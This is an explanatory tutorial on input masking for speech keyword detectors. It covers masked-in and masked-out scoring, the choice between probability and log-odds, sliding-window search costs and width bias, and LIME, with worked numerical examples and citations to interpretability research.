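# Input masking for locating the words behind a speech model's detection decision

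## What a speech detector reports and what masking tries to find

Input masking is a method for finding which part of a recording led a speech model to its output. An investigator silences one stretch of the audio, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old one.

A speech detector might receive a three-second recording and return 0.9 as the probability that the word "beach" occurs in it. That score applies to the whole recording and doesn't show when the word occurs. A linguist searching a large collection for "beach" needs the time to jump straight to the word. An engineer who doubts the detector needs to know whether the 0.9 came from "beach" or from "sand" and "waves" a second earlier. Masking can help both. If silencing half a second near the end lowers the score to 0.2, and silencing any other half-second barely changes it, the model probably depended on the half-second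 near the end.

### How a recording becomes a score

Olaleye, Oneață and Kamper (2022) worked with a detector of this kind in *Keyword localisation in untranscribed speech using visually grounded speech models*. The detector covers 67 English keywords, including "beach", and most speech detectors have variations of the same parts.

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech models commonly use 16,000 samples a second, so the three-second recording is a list of 48,000 numbers. Models group the samples into short slices called frames. Olaleye and colleagues described each frame by its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a small set of numbers that summarise how the frame's energy is distributed across frequencies. Other models learn their own description from the raw samples.

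An encoder, the largest part of the network, then turns the audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each step in time. The encoder of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, produces 50 vectors a second according to *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), or about 150 for the "beach" recording. Encoders mix neighbouring sounds, so each vector reflects more of the audio than its own time step. One encoder that Olaleye and colleagues tested stacks six convolutional layers, the first spanning 9 frames and the other five spanning 11 each. Each output vector therefore draws on 59 input frames, more than half a second of speech at the usual rate of 100 frames a second. In a transformer, the design behind Whisper, every vector can draw on the entire recording.

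Recordings differ in length, but the detector has to give one answer for each keyword, so a pooling step combines the sequence of vectors into a single vector. Max pooling keeps the largest value that each component of the vectors reaches at any moment. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the keyword. Pooling removes the timing information. After max pooling, a strong response at 0.4 seconds gives the same result as an equally strong one at 2.4 seconds.

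A small classifier turns the pooled vector into a number z for the keyword, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into a detection score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of about 2.2 gives 0.9. The scores for different keywords don't have to add up to a fixed total, so "beach" and "dog" can both score 0.9 on the same recording. To get a yes or a no, the user compares the score with a threshold, which Olaleye and colleagues set at 0.5 because that value worked best on their development data. Masking uses the score rather than the yes-or-no decision because a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 is informative even though the answer is still "yes".

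Olaleye and colleagues trained this detector on spoken captions of photographs, without labels showing when each word was spoken. An image classifier estimated which words suited each photograph, and the speech network learned to predict those estimates from the caption's audio. The classifier gives a photograph of a shore a high value for "beach" whether or not the speaker says the word, so the training also rewards the network for responding to other sounds that tend to occur in captions of beach photographs.

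Detectors of spoken intent have a similar structure. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that classifies spoken commands to a home assistant. Given "Turn up the bedroom heat", the model returns an action (increase), an object (heat) and a location (bedroom), each with a probability. Masking treats each probability as a separate detection score.

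### Attribution, and other ways to get it

An attribution gives each part of the input a number that measures how much that part contributed to a particular output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanation, a broader category that also includes rules, examples and counterfactual cases. They also argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, because a contribution is always a difference from some reference. When masking replaces audio with zeros, the reference is silence. If silencing half a second of audio lowers the score by 0.7, replacing that half second with noise might lower it by a different amount.

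Gradient methods work backwards through the network to compute how fast the output would change if each input value changed slightly. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this yields a value for every sample, tens of thousands for a few seconds of speech, which the investigator must then add up over frames or words. With masking, the investigator picks the stretch of sound first and gets one number for it. A third option is to use attention weights, since networks with attention pooling already compute a weight for each moment and the investigator can read off the largest. *Listening with Attention* (2026) sorts the candidate methods for speech recognisers into the same families, and cautions that crude masking can break the continuity of speech.

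Masking has the practical advantage of requiring only that one can run the model on an altered recording and read a graded score. Gradients require access to the network's internals, and attention weights exist only where the designer included an attention layer. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied masking to large audio-language models, which answer written questions about sound. They silenced half-second windows of ten-second scenes and tracked the logits (raw scores, before conversion to probabilities) behind the answers "yes" and "no". They list the need for access to logits as a limit on which models can be studied this way. If a service returned only the word "yes", a researcher would see no effect from masking until the answer flipped.

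It also matters whether we mask the raw waveform or the model's internal vectors. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) recommends zeroing the waveform, because the internal vectors can overlap in time. With the 59-frame encoder, for example, blanking the one vector at the centre of "beach" leaves most of the word in the neighbouring vectors.

### Where the method came from

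Occlusion, the older name for masking, came into wide use through work on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. When the square hid the face but left a ball in view, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in one of the network's upper layers, but the final output was most sensitive to the wheel. The car result is a good reason to measure the output itself, since a strong response inside a network need not determine its answer.

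Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) soon did the same with words in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, which introduced an "omission score". To score "black" in "the black dog is running", they ran a network on the sentence with and without the word and took the distance between the two sentence vectors as the word's importance. Their network matched sentences to pictures, and dropping "pizza" from one caption changed the best match from a pizza on a plate to a table with salad-like dishes.

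Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured how the log-likelihood of the correct label changed when they erased a word. Some of their scores were negative, meaning that the model did better without the word. For example, "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" pulled the model away from the correct label, which was strongly positive. Scores can also be negative in speech, when silencing a segment raises the detection score.

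Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 such methods can each be described by three independent choices: how the method removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results for each part. For the "beach" detector, a simple set of choices is to replace a segment with zeros, measure the detection score, and report how much the score falls when only that segment is missing. The table lists the choices in the studies described so far.

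| Study | How the part is removed | What is measured | How it is summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus | Grey square over an image patch | Probability of the correct class | One patch at a time |
| Kádár and colleagues | Word left out | Vector for the whole sentence | One word at a time |
| Li and colleagues | Word erased | Log-likelihood of the correct label | One word at a time |
| Olaleye and colleagues | Zeros over a segment, or over everything else | Detection score | One segment at a time |
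| Pastor and colleagues | Zeros over a word | Probability of the predicted class | One word at a time, or a linear model fitted to many combinations (LIME) |
| Morais and colleagues | Zeros over half-second windows | Gap between the "yes" and "no" logits | Average over several orders of removal (approximate Shapley values) |

The framework also provides a test for whether a removal is complete. After a complete removal, the model's output must not depend on what the removed part contained. Replacing a word with zeros passes, since the model receives the same silence whichever word was there. Blurring an image patch fails because large shapes remain visible, and by the same reasoning, halving the volume of a word would fail too.

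The choice of summary largely determines how many times the model must be run. Removing segments one at a time takes one run per segment, plus the original run. Exact Shapley values need every combination, which for 20 windows is more than a million runs; Morais and colleagues used only 200 per question. Covert and colleagues note that removing parts one at a time neglects interactions between them. They also describe the reverse, which adds a single part to an otherwise empty input. Their chart of existing methods has no entry that combines this summary with setting removed parts to zero. The variant that keeps one segment and silences the rest would roughly fit there.

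### Two questions, and the times needed to answer them

People use masking on speech to find out where in the recording the speaker said a word and which sound the model relied on. Someone who can hear the recording clearly and has a transcript can check the word's location, but listening can't show which sound the model relied on, because that is a fact about the model.

Checking word times by hand is slow, so researchers use forced alignment. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as automatically matching words and phonemes (speech sounds) to times in a recording whose transcript is already known. The Montreal Forced Aligner, the most widely used tool, looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary to get its phonemes. An acoustic model scores how well each 10-millisecond step of audio fits each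 phoneme, and a search finds the best way to align the whole sequence with the recording while keeping the phonemes in order. A word starts where the alignment moves from the last phoneme of the previous word to the first phoneme of that word.

The resulting times are good but not exact. *FuseAlign* (2026) reports an average word-boundary error of 19 to 25 milliseconds for the current Montreal aligner on two standard English collections. Human transcribers differ from one another by about as much. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) cites four transcribers of conversational English who placed the same boundaries 26 milliseconds apart on average. Zolkepli measured an error of 36.5 milliseconds for the Montreal aligner on real landline calls.

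Aligners that reuse a CTC speech recogniser make a more systematic error. Such a recogniser outputs each character in a brief spike and a blank the rest of the time, so the aligner marks words as shorter than they are. With one such model, Zolkepli found that the marked words started a median of 33 milliseconds late and ended 26 milliseconds early.

These errors affect masking in two ways, because forced alignment is used both to check proposed word locations and to decide what to silence. Olaleye and colleagues counted a proposed location as correct if it fell inside the aligned word. In one of their near misses, the detector's best location for "boy" lay on the border with the next word, "in", and they suspect that the alignment may have been at fault. Pastor and colleagues chose which samples to silence using word times from WhisperX, a tool that aligns with a CTC model. If its words come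 out short in the way Zolkepli describes, a little sound at each edge of a "silenced" word stays audible.

The sound the model relied on will often be the word itself, since the sound of "beach" is the obvious evidence for "beach". But the model can also rely on a different word. When the detector of Olaleye and colleagues was given the keyword "ocean", it most often pointed to "surfer". That is an error in keyword search, but it may be a correct attribution, because "surfer" may be what raised the score. A model can also rely on the right stretch of sound and still give a wrong answer. In the tests by Morais and colleagues, between 67% and 73% of each model's wrong answers drew disproportionately on the sound that the question was about.

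## Masking a segment out and keeping only that segment

Silencing a segment tests whether the detector's score drops without it, and silencing everything else tests whether that segment alone is enough to produce a high score. Olaleye and colleagues call these the masked-out and masked-in approaches, and both start from the same mask.

### From mask to score

In a two-second recording of "surfers cross the sandy beach", the word "sandy" might fill the third half-second. At 16,000 samples a second, the recording **a** is a list of 32,000 numbers. The mask **m** is a list of the same length, with a 1 at samples 16,001 to 24,000 and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written **a** ⊙ **m**, leaves "sandy" unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Swapping the ones and zeros gives the opposite mask, 1 − **m**, and **a** ⊙ (1 − **m**) is the full recording with silence in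 place of "sandy". The investigator runs either version through the detector and reads the score for "beach".

With DNN standing for the network up to the number z for the keyword, and σ for the sigmoid function, Olaleye and colleagues compute these two values for each segment:

masked-in: σ(DNN(**a** ⊙ **m**))

masked-out: 1 − σ(DNN(**a** ⊙ (1 − **m**)))

In their system, **a** holds frames of cepstral coefficients instead of raw samples, so the mask zeroes whole frames. They describe the masked-in step as cutting out a segment and padding it with zeros to the utterance's original length. Multiplying by the mask does both at once. The detector would accept the unpadded segment, but padding keeps the length the same in every run, so differences in score can't come from differences in duration.

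They subtract the masked-out probability from 1 so that the highest value marks the likeliest location in both forms. This ranks the segments in the same order as the fall in the detection score does. If p is the score of the untouched recording and q is the score with one segment silenced, the fall is p − q and the value in the formula is 1 − q. These differ by 1 − p, which is the same for every segment of the recording.

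The formula and the fall in score differ between recordings. Suppose someone talks about dogs, and the detector gives "beach" a score of 0.10 whether or not we silence a segment. The formula then gives every segment 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, although none of them had any effect. The fall in score is 0 for every segment, so it is the better attribution.

### One utterance through both forms

The scores below are invented. The full recording of "surfers cross the sandy beach" scores 0.90 for "beach", and a silent recording of the same length scores 0.05.

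| Segment | Score with the segment silenced | 1 minus that score | Fall from 0.90 | Score with only the segment kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "surfers" | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| "cross the" | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| "sandy" | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| "beach" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both forms of masking rank "beach" first, so either gives the same answer if the goal is only to locate the word. They differ on "surfers" and "sandy". Kept alone, "surfers" scores 0.55, enough for a "yes" at a threshold of 0.5, yet silencing it lowers the score by only 0.02 because "sandy beach" is still there. A detector trained on photo captions could easily behave like this, since surfers and beaches tend to appear in the same pictures. "Sandy" does almost nothing alone, but silencing it lowers the score by 0.12, perhaps because it helps the network tell an unclear "beach" from "peach".

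A masked-in score should also be compared with the score for silence, which isn't always near zero. The 0.08 for "sandy" is only 0.03 above it. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of three classifiers of everyday sounds returned 0.27 for "music" when its input was completely zeroed. For that classifier, a masked-in "music" score of 0.27 would be no evidence that the kept segment contained music. Running the detector once on an all-zero input gives the baseline, and subtracting it from every segment's score doesn't change their ranking.

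### Needed or enough

A segment with a high score on one form may not have a high score on the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why for a closely related method. Activation patching swaps numbers inside a network between two runs, whereas masking changes the input. Putting a working part into a broken run shows whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a broken part into a working run shows whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

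Their explanation uses two small circuits, which carry over to audio. Suppose a detector for "football" responds only when it finds both "foot" and "ball". Silencing either half removes the detection, so the masked-out form identifies both halves. Keeping only one half gives a low score, so the masked-in form identifies neither. Now suppose a detector responds to either "surfers" or "beach". Each word is enough alone, so the masked-in form identifies both. Silencing one word hardly changes the score because the other is still there, so an investigator who ran only the masked-out form would wrongly conclude that neither word mattered.

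*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in an idealised network, different quantities determine whether one component is sufficient and whether it is necessary, and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. The proof includes cases with two or more components in which inserting any one of them flips the decision but removing any one doesn't.

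Research on text has names for both tests. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) evaluates rationales, the snippets of a text that supposedly support a model's answer. "Comprehensiveness" is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the snippet, so it corresponds to the masked-out fall. "Sufficiency" is the full score minus the score of the snippet alone, so lower is better. In the example, "beach" has a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, against 0.35 for "surfers" and 0.82 for "sandy".

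These two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. "Surfers" and "sandy" are such a pair, with "sandy" ranking higher on comprehensiveness and "surfers" on sufficiency. They argue that the measures test different claims about the model rather than imperfectly measuring one true quantity, and that the investigator has to justify the choice by what the explanation is for. That seems right for speech. An engineer should keep only "surfers" to find out whether that word could set off a false detection in another recording, and silence the last word to find out whether this detection would survive a cough over it.

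One can also require a mask to pass both tests at once. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, trained a second network to produce a mask for each recording. The training rewards a mask if the classifier stays confident on the part the mask keeps and loses confidence on the part it removes. A further penalty favours small masks, since a mask could otherwise pass both tests by keeping the entire recording.

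### What the sign means

A positive masked-out fall means the segment was raising the score. The fall is negative when silencing the segment raises the score, as with the −0.02 for "cross the".

A yes/no detector can only choose between "present" and "absent", so a segment with a negative fall counts as evidence against the keyword. The segment may sound like something that rarely accompanies "beach", or it may interfere with the evidence from its neighbours. The silence itself may also have raised the score. A value of −0.02 is too small to tell which explanation is right.

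When a model chooses among many classes, a negative score may also mean that the segment pushes the prediction towards another class, as Pastor and colleagues note. This happens because the softmax function, which such models use to turn raw scores into probabilities, makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a command model might give raw scores of 2 to "increase", 1 to "decrease" and 0 to "deactivate". The probability of "increase" is then e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67. Silencing a word whose only effect was to add 1 to "decrease" changes the raw scores to 2, 0 and 0, which raises the probability of "increase" to 0.79. The word gets a score of −0.12 for "increase" although it contained no evidence about "increase". Computing the fall in probability for every class would reveal this, because the word's score for "decrease" would be about 0.14. The keyword scores in the "beach"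 detector don't compete in this way.

The investigator must also measure the same class throughout. If silencing a word changes the model's top answer from "increase" to "decrease", the relevant number is still the probability of "increase". Shanklin and colleagues define the score so that, on every altered input, it still refers to the class predicted for the original input.

A kept segment can also score higher than the full recording. Paissan and colleagues tested their masks on environmental sounds mixed with background noise, and for 36% of the clips the classifier's confidence was higher for the kept part than for the whole clip, because the removed part had been lowering it.

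### Probability or log-odds

So far every fall has been a difference between two probabilities. The main alternative is a difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99.

The choice between probability and log-odds can change the size of an effect a great deal. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.60 to 0.56 are both 0.04 in probability, but in log-odds the first is about 1.65 and the second about 0.16, ten times smaller. This is because the first fall reduces the odds from 99 to 1 to 19 to 1, while the second reduces them only from 1.5 to 1 to about 1.27 to 1.

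When a detector ends in a sigmoid, the log-odds of its output probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal z, the number that the classifier computed before applying the sigmoid. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) masked parts of each recording and took the log-odds of the class that the model had originally detected. One of the models detects the word "little" in recordings of people reading aloud.

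The case for log-odds is that the sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. Lowering z by 2 takes the score from 0.73 to 0.27 if z starts at 1, but only from 0.999 to 0.993 if z starts at 7. The network loses the same amount of evidence in both cases, but the probability falls about 80 times as far in the first. Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar example for language models, in which adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

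This flattening, called saturation, can make a detector's evidence look duplicated when it isn't. Suppose another invented detector adds a fixed amount to z for each segment. Silence gives −3, "surfers" adds 3, "sandy" adds 3 and "beach" adds 5, for a total of 8 and a score of 0.9997. Silencing "beach" lowers z to 3, but the score is still 0.95, so on the probability scale the most important word appears to account for less than 0.05. Keeping only "beach" gives a z of 2 and a score of 0.88. Judging by probabilities, we'd conclude that "beach" was enough but not needed, and look for a second word that could replace it. In log-odds, the effect of "beach" is 5 whether we silence it or keep it alone.

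Log-odds therefore help interpret a disagreement between the two forms. If segments only add to z, silencing a segment lowers z by as much as adding that segment to silence raises it. In the earlier table, silencing "surfers" lowers the log-odds by 0.2, while keeping only "surfers" raises them by 3.1 over silence. The sigmoid can't explain a gap that large, so the detector must be combining "surfers" with the other segments in some way other than adding.

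The same problem occurs near zero, where it hides evidence against a keyword. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a language model, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found two components in the model that push it away from the right answer, "Mary". Zhang and Nanda restored one component at a time in a run on an altered sentence, much as masked-in restores one segment in a silent recording. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the altered run, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two harmful components lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the ordinary variation between components. When they altered the sentence more heavily, the starting probability was 0.0005, and neither component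 could be detected from the change in probability. Both could still be detected from the difference between the two names' logits. Likewise, a masked-in run that starts from a silent score of 0.05 for "beach" can fall by at most 0.05, so it can barely show that a segment is evidence against the word.

If we silence one segment at a time in one recording and want only the segment with the largest fall, we find the same segment using probabilities or log-odds, unless the software has rounded the probabilities into ties. This is because a higher probability always means higher log-odds. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) points this out and uses log-odds to choose among image crops with probabilities close to 100%. The scale matters when we compare falls across recordings, average them, or fit a linear model to many combinations of segments.

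Log-odds also have weaknesses. They have no upper limit, so a move from 0.99999 to 0.9999 counts as 2.3, more than a move from 0.9 to 0.5, though hardly any user would notice it. Rounding makes this worse, because a reported probability of 1.00 has infinite log-odds. In 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid itself returns exactly 1 once z passes about 17, so it is better to read z directly where possible. Someone who acts on a threshold of 0.5 may also reasonably care more about a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 than about a larger change in log-odds that leaves the answer at "yes". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since the extra ones take almost no computation once the model has run, and trusting the difference in logits most where they disagree. Sarpong and Commey use the class's raw score before the softmax as the quantity to explain, and argue that studies should report such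 choices.

For a model with many classes, that raw score differs from the log-odds. In the command example, when the word supporting "decrease" was silenced, the raw score for "increase" stayed at 2 while its log-odds rose from about 0.7 to 1.3. That word's attribution is therefore zero under the raw score but negative under the log-odds. The raw score is the better choice for finding what supported "increase", and the log-odds are better for finding why "increase" outscored the other commands.

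### When the detector answers in words

When a large audio-language model is asked whether a recording contains the word "beach", it computes a logit for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next, and then produces "yes" or "no". It has no sigmoid for "beach", so the quantity to measure is the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no".

Morais and colleagues define a margin, m = L_yes − L_no. Each term combines the logits of several tokens, because "Yes" and "yes" are separate entries in the model's vocabulary. The margin plays the same role as z in an ordinary detector. With one token for each answer, the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no" equals e^m, so m is the log-odds of "yes" when those are the only two options.

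Subtracting the "no" logit from the "yes" logit removes changes that have nothing to do with the question. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 14 and "no" has 11, and silencing a segment lowers both by 2 because the model becomes more likely to begin its answer with "The recording". The probability of "yes" falls, but the difference is still 3, so the segment correctly gets an attribution of zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can change because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong one's fell, and that general damage to a model can look like a specific effect. In masking, a gap that disrupts the model may pull the two logits towards each other. The difference then shrinks, and the silenced segment looks like evidence for "yes" even if any gap of that length would have had the same effect. Recording the two logits separately makes this easier to spot.

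Morais and colleagues explain m when the model answers "yes" and −m when it answers "no", so a positive attribution always supports the model's answer, correct or not.

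## Sliding a window to find the best location

In the examples so far, we knew where each word began and ended. A linguist working with untranscribed speech doesn't know this, so they have to try many stretches of audio and compare the scores.

### The search

With masked-in scores, the search for one keyword has four steps:

1. Choose several window widths, such as 200, 300, 400, 500 and 600 ms, and a step, which is the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next.
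2. For each width, list every window that fits inside the recording.
3. For each window, silence everything outside it, run the detector and record the score.
4. Find the window with the highest score and return its position.

For masked-out scores, step 3 silences the window itself and step 4 looks for the lowest score.

Olaleye and colleagues used windows from 200 to 600 ms wide. Olaleye (2023) reports that these limits came from rough tuning on development data in *Visually Grounded Keyword Detection and Localisation for Low-Resource Languages*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments. Olaleye reduces each location to a single point in time, partly because even models trained on transcripts struggle to find a word's exact start and end. The middle of the window is the obvious point to return.

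### What the search costs

A recording of length T contains (T − w)/s + 1 windows of width w at step s, with the division rounded down. The detector runs once per window, so the step largely determines the amount of computation.

Olaleye and colleagues describe consecutive segments as "overlapping by 30 ms". Taken literally, this means each window starts 30 ms before the previous one ends, so 200 ms windows start 170 ms apart and 600 ms windows start 570 ms apart. They may have meant instead that windows start 30 ms apart. For a three-second recording, that would give about nine times as many windows in total.

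| Width | Runs with a 30 ms overlap | Runs with a 30 ms step |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 17 | 94 |
| 300 ms | 11 | 91 |
| 400 ms | 8 | 87 |
| 500 ms | 6 | 84 |
| 600 ms | 5 | 81 |
| Total | 47 | 437 |

The thesis repeats the wording. But both works cite *Semantic query-by-example speech search using visual grounding* (Kamper, Anastassiou and Livescu, 2019) as the source of their method for cutting up the audio, and that paper uses the same limits of 200 and 600 ms "with a step of 30 ms". The second reading is therefore much more likely. None of the three works lists the widths between the limits, so the five in the table are an assumption. If the widths also increased in steps of 30 ms, there would be 14 of them and 1,225 runs.

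Kamper and colleagues also measured how dense windows affect speed and accuracy in a large search. They turned about 2,000 spoken queries and 4,000 recordings into vectors and looked for close matches. Comparing each query with one vector per recording took less than a minute on a single processor, while comparing it with a vector for every window took 621 minutes. These times exclude computing the vectors. With the windows, 56.0% of the ten best matches contained the query word, compared with 27.5% without them.

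Padding increases the computation that masking requires. Over 437 runs, a detector processes almost 22 minutes of audio if every window is padded to three seconds. Cropping the windows instead would reduce that to less than three minutes, but not every model works well on short inputs. Roy (2026), in *Zero-Shot Temporal Localisation of Audio Deepfakes in Multi-Speaker Conversations*, ran detectors of synthetic speech on two-second windows. One of them needed a longer input, so Roy repeated each window to fill it, and that detector then labelled more than 80% of the speech in genuine meeting recordings as fake.

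If the detector returns all 67 keyword scores at once, a single search covers every keyword. With attention pooling, the search can still reuse the encoder's output for every keyword, but it has to rerun the pooling and the classifier for each one.

### When a word falls between two windows

Suppose a speaker says "beach" from 1.50 to 1.74 seconds into a three-second recording. With 300 ms windows and the literal 30 ms overlap, one window runs from 1.35 to 1.65 seconds and the next from 1.62 to 1.92. The first contains 150 ms of the word and the second 120 ms, so no masked-in run at this width gives the detector all of "beach". When masking out, silencing either window leaves about half of the word audible, which may be enough to keep the score high. With a 30 ms step, one window runs from 1.47 to 1.77 seconds and covers the whole word.

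A window of width w contains a word of length L only if it starts within a particular interval of length w − L. The search is sure to include such a window only if the step is no longer than w − L. A 30 ms step with 300 ms windows therefore covers every word up to 270 ms long. With a 30 ms overlap, the step is w − 30, so the search is guaranteed to cover only words of 30 ms or less, whatever the width. Longer words may still fit by chance, as "beach" does in one of the 400 ms windows here. This is more likely with wide windows, so a coarse step favours them.

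A coarse step can also miss the end of the recording. In the literal version, the last 600 ms window ends at 2.88 seconds, so the search never tests the final 120 ms at that width. Adding a window that ends where the recording ends fixes this.

### Narrow and wide windows

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) warns that when masking recordings of brain activity, very wide windows can hide local patterns, while very narrow ones may remove too little to affect the output. Masking works the same way in speech. A 200 ms window is too short for our 240 ms "beach" and might keep something closer to "each".

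A 240 ms word is typical. In *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced single words in recordings of six languages with cloned speech. The replacements lasted 242 ms on average, mostly between 100 and 500 ms. A 600 ms window is therefore likely to include parts of neighbouring words. Its middle may also fall outside the word it contains, which can happen whenever the window is more than twice as long as the word.

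Wide windows tend to get the best scores in both forms of masking, which makes their extra width more harmful. Suppose "sandy" comes just before "beach", from 1.20 to 1.50 seconds, and the detector adds up evidence. Silence gives a z of −3, "beach" adds 5, "sandy" adds 0.5 and the other words add nothing.

| Window | Score with only the window kept | Score with the window silenced |
|---|---|---|
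| 300 ms, covering "beach" | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| 600 ms, covering "sandy beach" | 0.92 | 0.05 |

The wide window has the higher masked-in score and the lower masked-out score, so both searches select it. But any 600 ms window that covers both words is centered in "sandy" or exactly on the boundary. The search would miss "beach" even though that word supplied ten times as much evidence.

The same thing happens whenever additional speech never lowers the keyword's score, because keeping more audio can then only raise the score and silencing more can only lower it. The two forms can therefore agree and still share this bias. In real detectors the bias is only a tendency, because a neighbouring word can also lower the keyword's score.

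Learned masks have the same bias. The formula used by Paissan and colleagues tests both the audio a mask keeps and the audio it removes. The second test rewards a mask when the classifier finds no evidence in the removed audio, which is easier to achieve if the mask keeps more of the recording. This suggests that both tests encourage larger masks, although Paissan and colleagues write that only the first does and that the second encourages smaller ones. Only the penalty on size clearly favors smaller masks.

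### Correcting for width

The simplest correction is to use one width, so that no window has an advantage from its length. With a 300 ms window and a 30 ms step, this also cuts the search from 437 runs to 91. But the window fits poorly around words much shorter or longer than it is.

Another option is to subtract a length penalty from each window's score, preferably in log-odds so that the sigmoid doesn't compress the differences. In the "sandy beach" example, the extra 300 ms adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A penalty of 2 per second subtracts 0.6 for that extra length, so the narrower window now ranks first. But if the penalty is too large, the search will pick a fragment of "beach" over the whole word. Choosing a good penalty requires some recordings with known word times.

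A third approach keeps all the scores rather than only the best one. For each moment in the recording, we average the scores of all the windows that cover it, which gives a curve over time.

A hypothetical detector that scores 1 when a masked-in window contains all of "beach" and 0 otherwise shows why this helps. With 600 ms windows and a 30 ms step, 13 windows tie for the top score, and four of them are centered outside the word. Each moment in the recording lies in 20 windows. During "beach", those 20 include all 13 successful windows, so the curve peaks there at 13/20, or 0.65. It falls to about half that value about 180 ms before or after the word.

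Averaging scores from overlapping windows can't recover detail that the windows didn't measure. Roy moved two-second windows along one-minute conversations in one-second steps and combined the scores into a curve with ten values per second. Roy points out that the curve's real resolution is about one second, not a tenth of a second, and that boundaries blur over about two seconds.

Roy also tested further smoothing, measuring overlap as the time shared by the proposed and true fake stretches divided by the time covered by either. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of the 21 values around it, raised the overlap from 0.877 to 0.904. Adding a second kind of smoothing and a two-threshold rule for marking the start and end of a stretch lowered it to 0.886, and a final adjustment of the boundaries brought it back up to 0.893. However, the matched boundaries in the main test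 were off by 3.5 seconds on average. The fake stretches in that test lasted 12 seconds or more, but the same error would make the method useless for locating single words.

### LIME: masking random combinations

Each run of the window search silences or keeps one continuous stretch of audio. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) silences random combinations of segments and then estimates how much each segment contributed.

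The investigator first divides the recording into d segments and makes many copies, each with a random selection of segments set to zero. A list of numbers x₁ to x_d describes each copy, with a 1 for every segment that is still audible and a 0 for every silent one. After running the detector on all the copies, the investigator fits a linear model to the scores:

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_dx_d

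The fit minimises the squared differences between g(x) and the detector's scores, and copies that resemble the original recording count more. The fitted weights w₁ to w_d are the attributions.

In a recording with only two segments, "surfers" and "beach", a detector might give scores of 0.05 for silence, 0.55 for "surfers" alone, 0.70 for "beach" alone and 0.90 for both. If all four copies count equally, LIME's weight for "beach" is the average score with the word (0.80) minus the average score without it (0.30), or 0.50. This is the average of the masked-in effect, which is the 0.65 that "beach" adds to silence, and the masked-out effect, which is the 0.35 that the full recording loses without it. Giving more importance to copies near the original moves the result towards the masked-out effect.

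With more segments, there are too many combinations to try them all, so the results depend on which copies the program draws. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) reports that repeating the analysis with too few copies can produce different explanations. For 20 segments (five slices of time by four bands of frequency), its preliminary test suggested that 8,192 copies were enough for stable results. That is almost 19 times as many runs of the model as the 437-window search. Finding only the most important segment may take fewer copies than estimating all 20 weights reliably.

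*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes several ways to choose the segments of a recording. One version for sound divides the recording by time, frequency or both, and another first separates the sources, such as voice and drums. Only the divisions in time help to locate a word.

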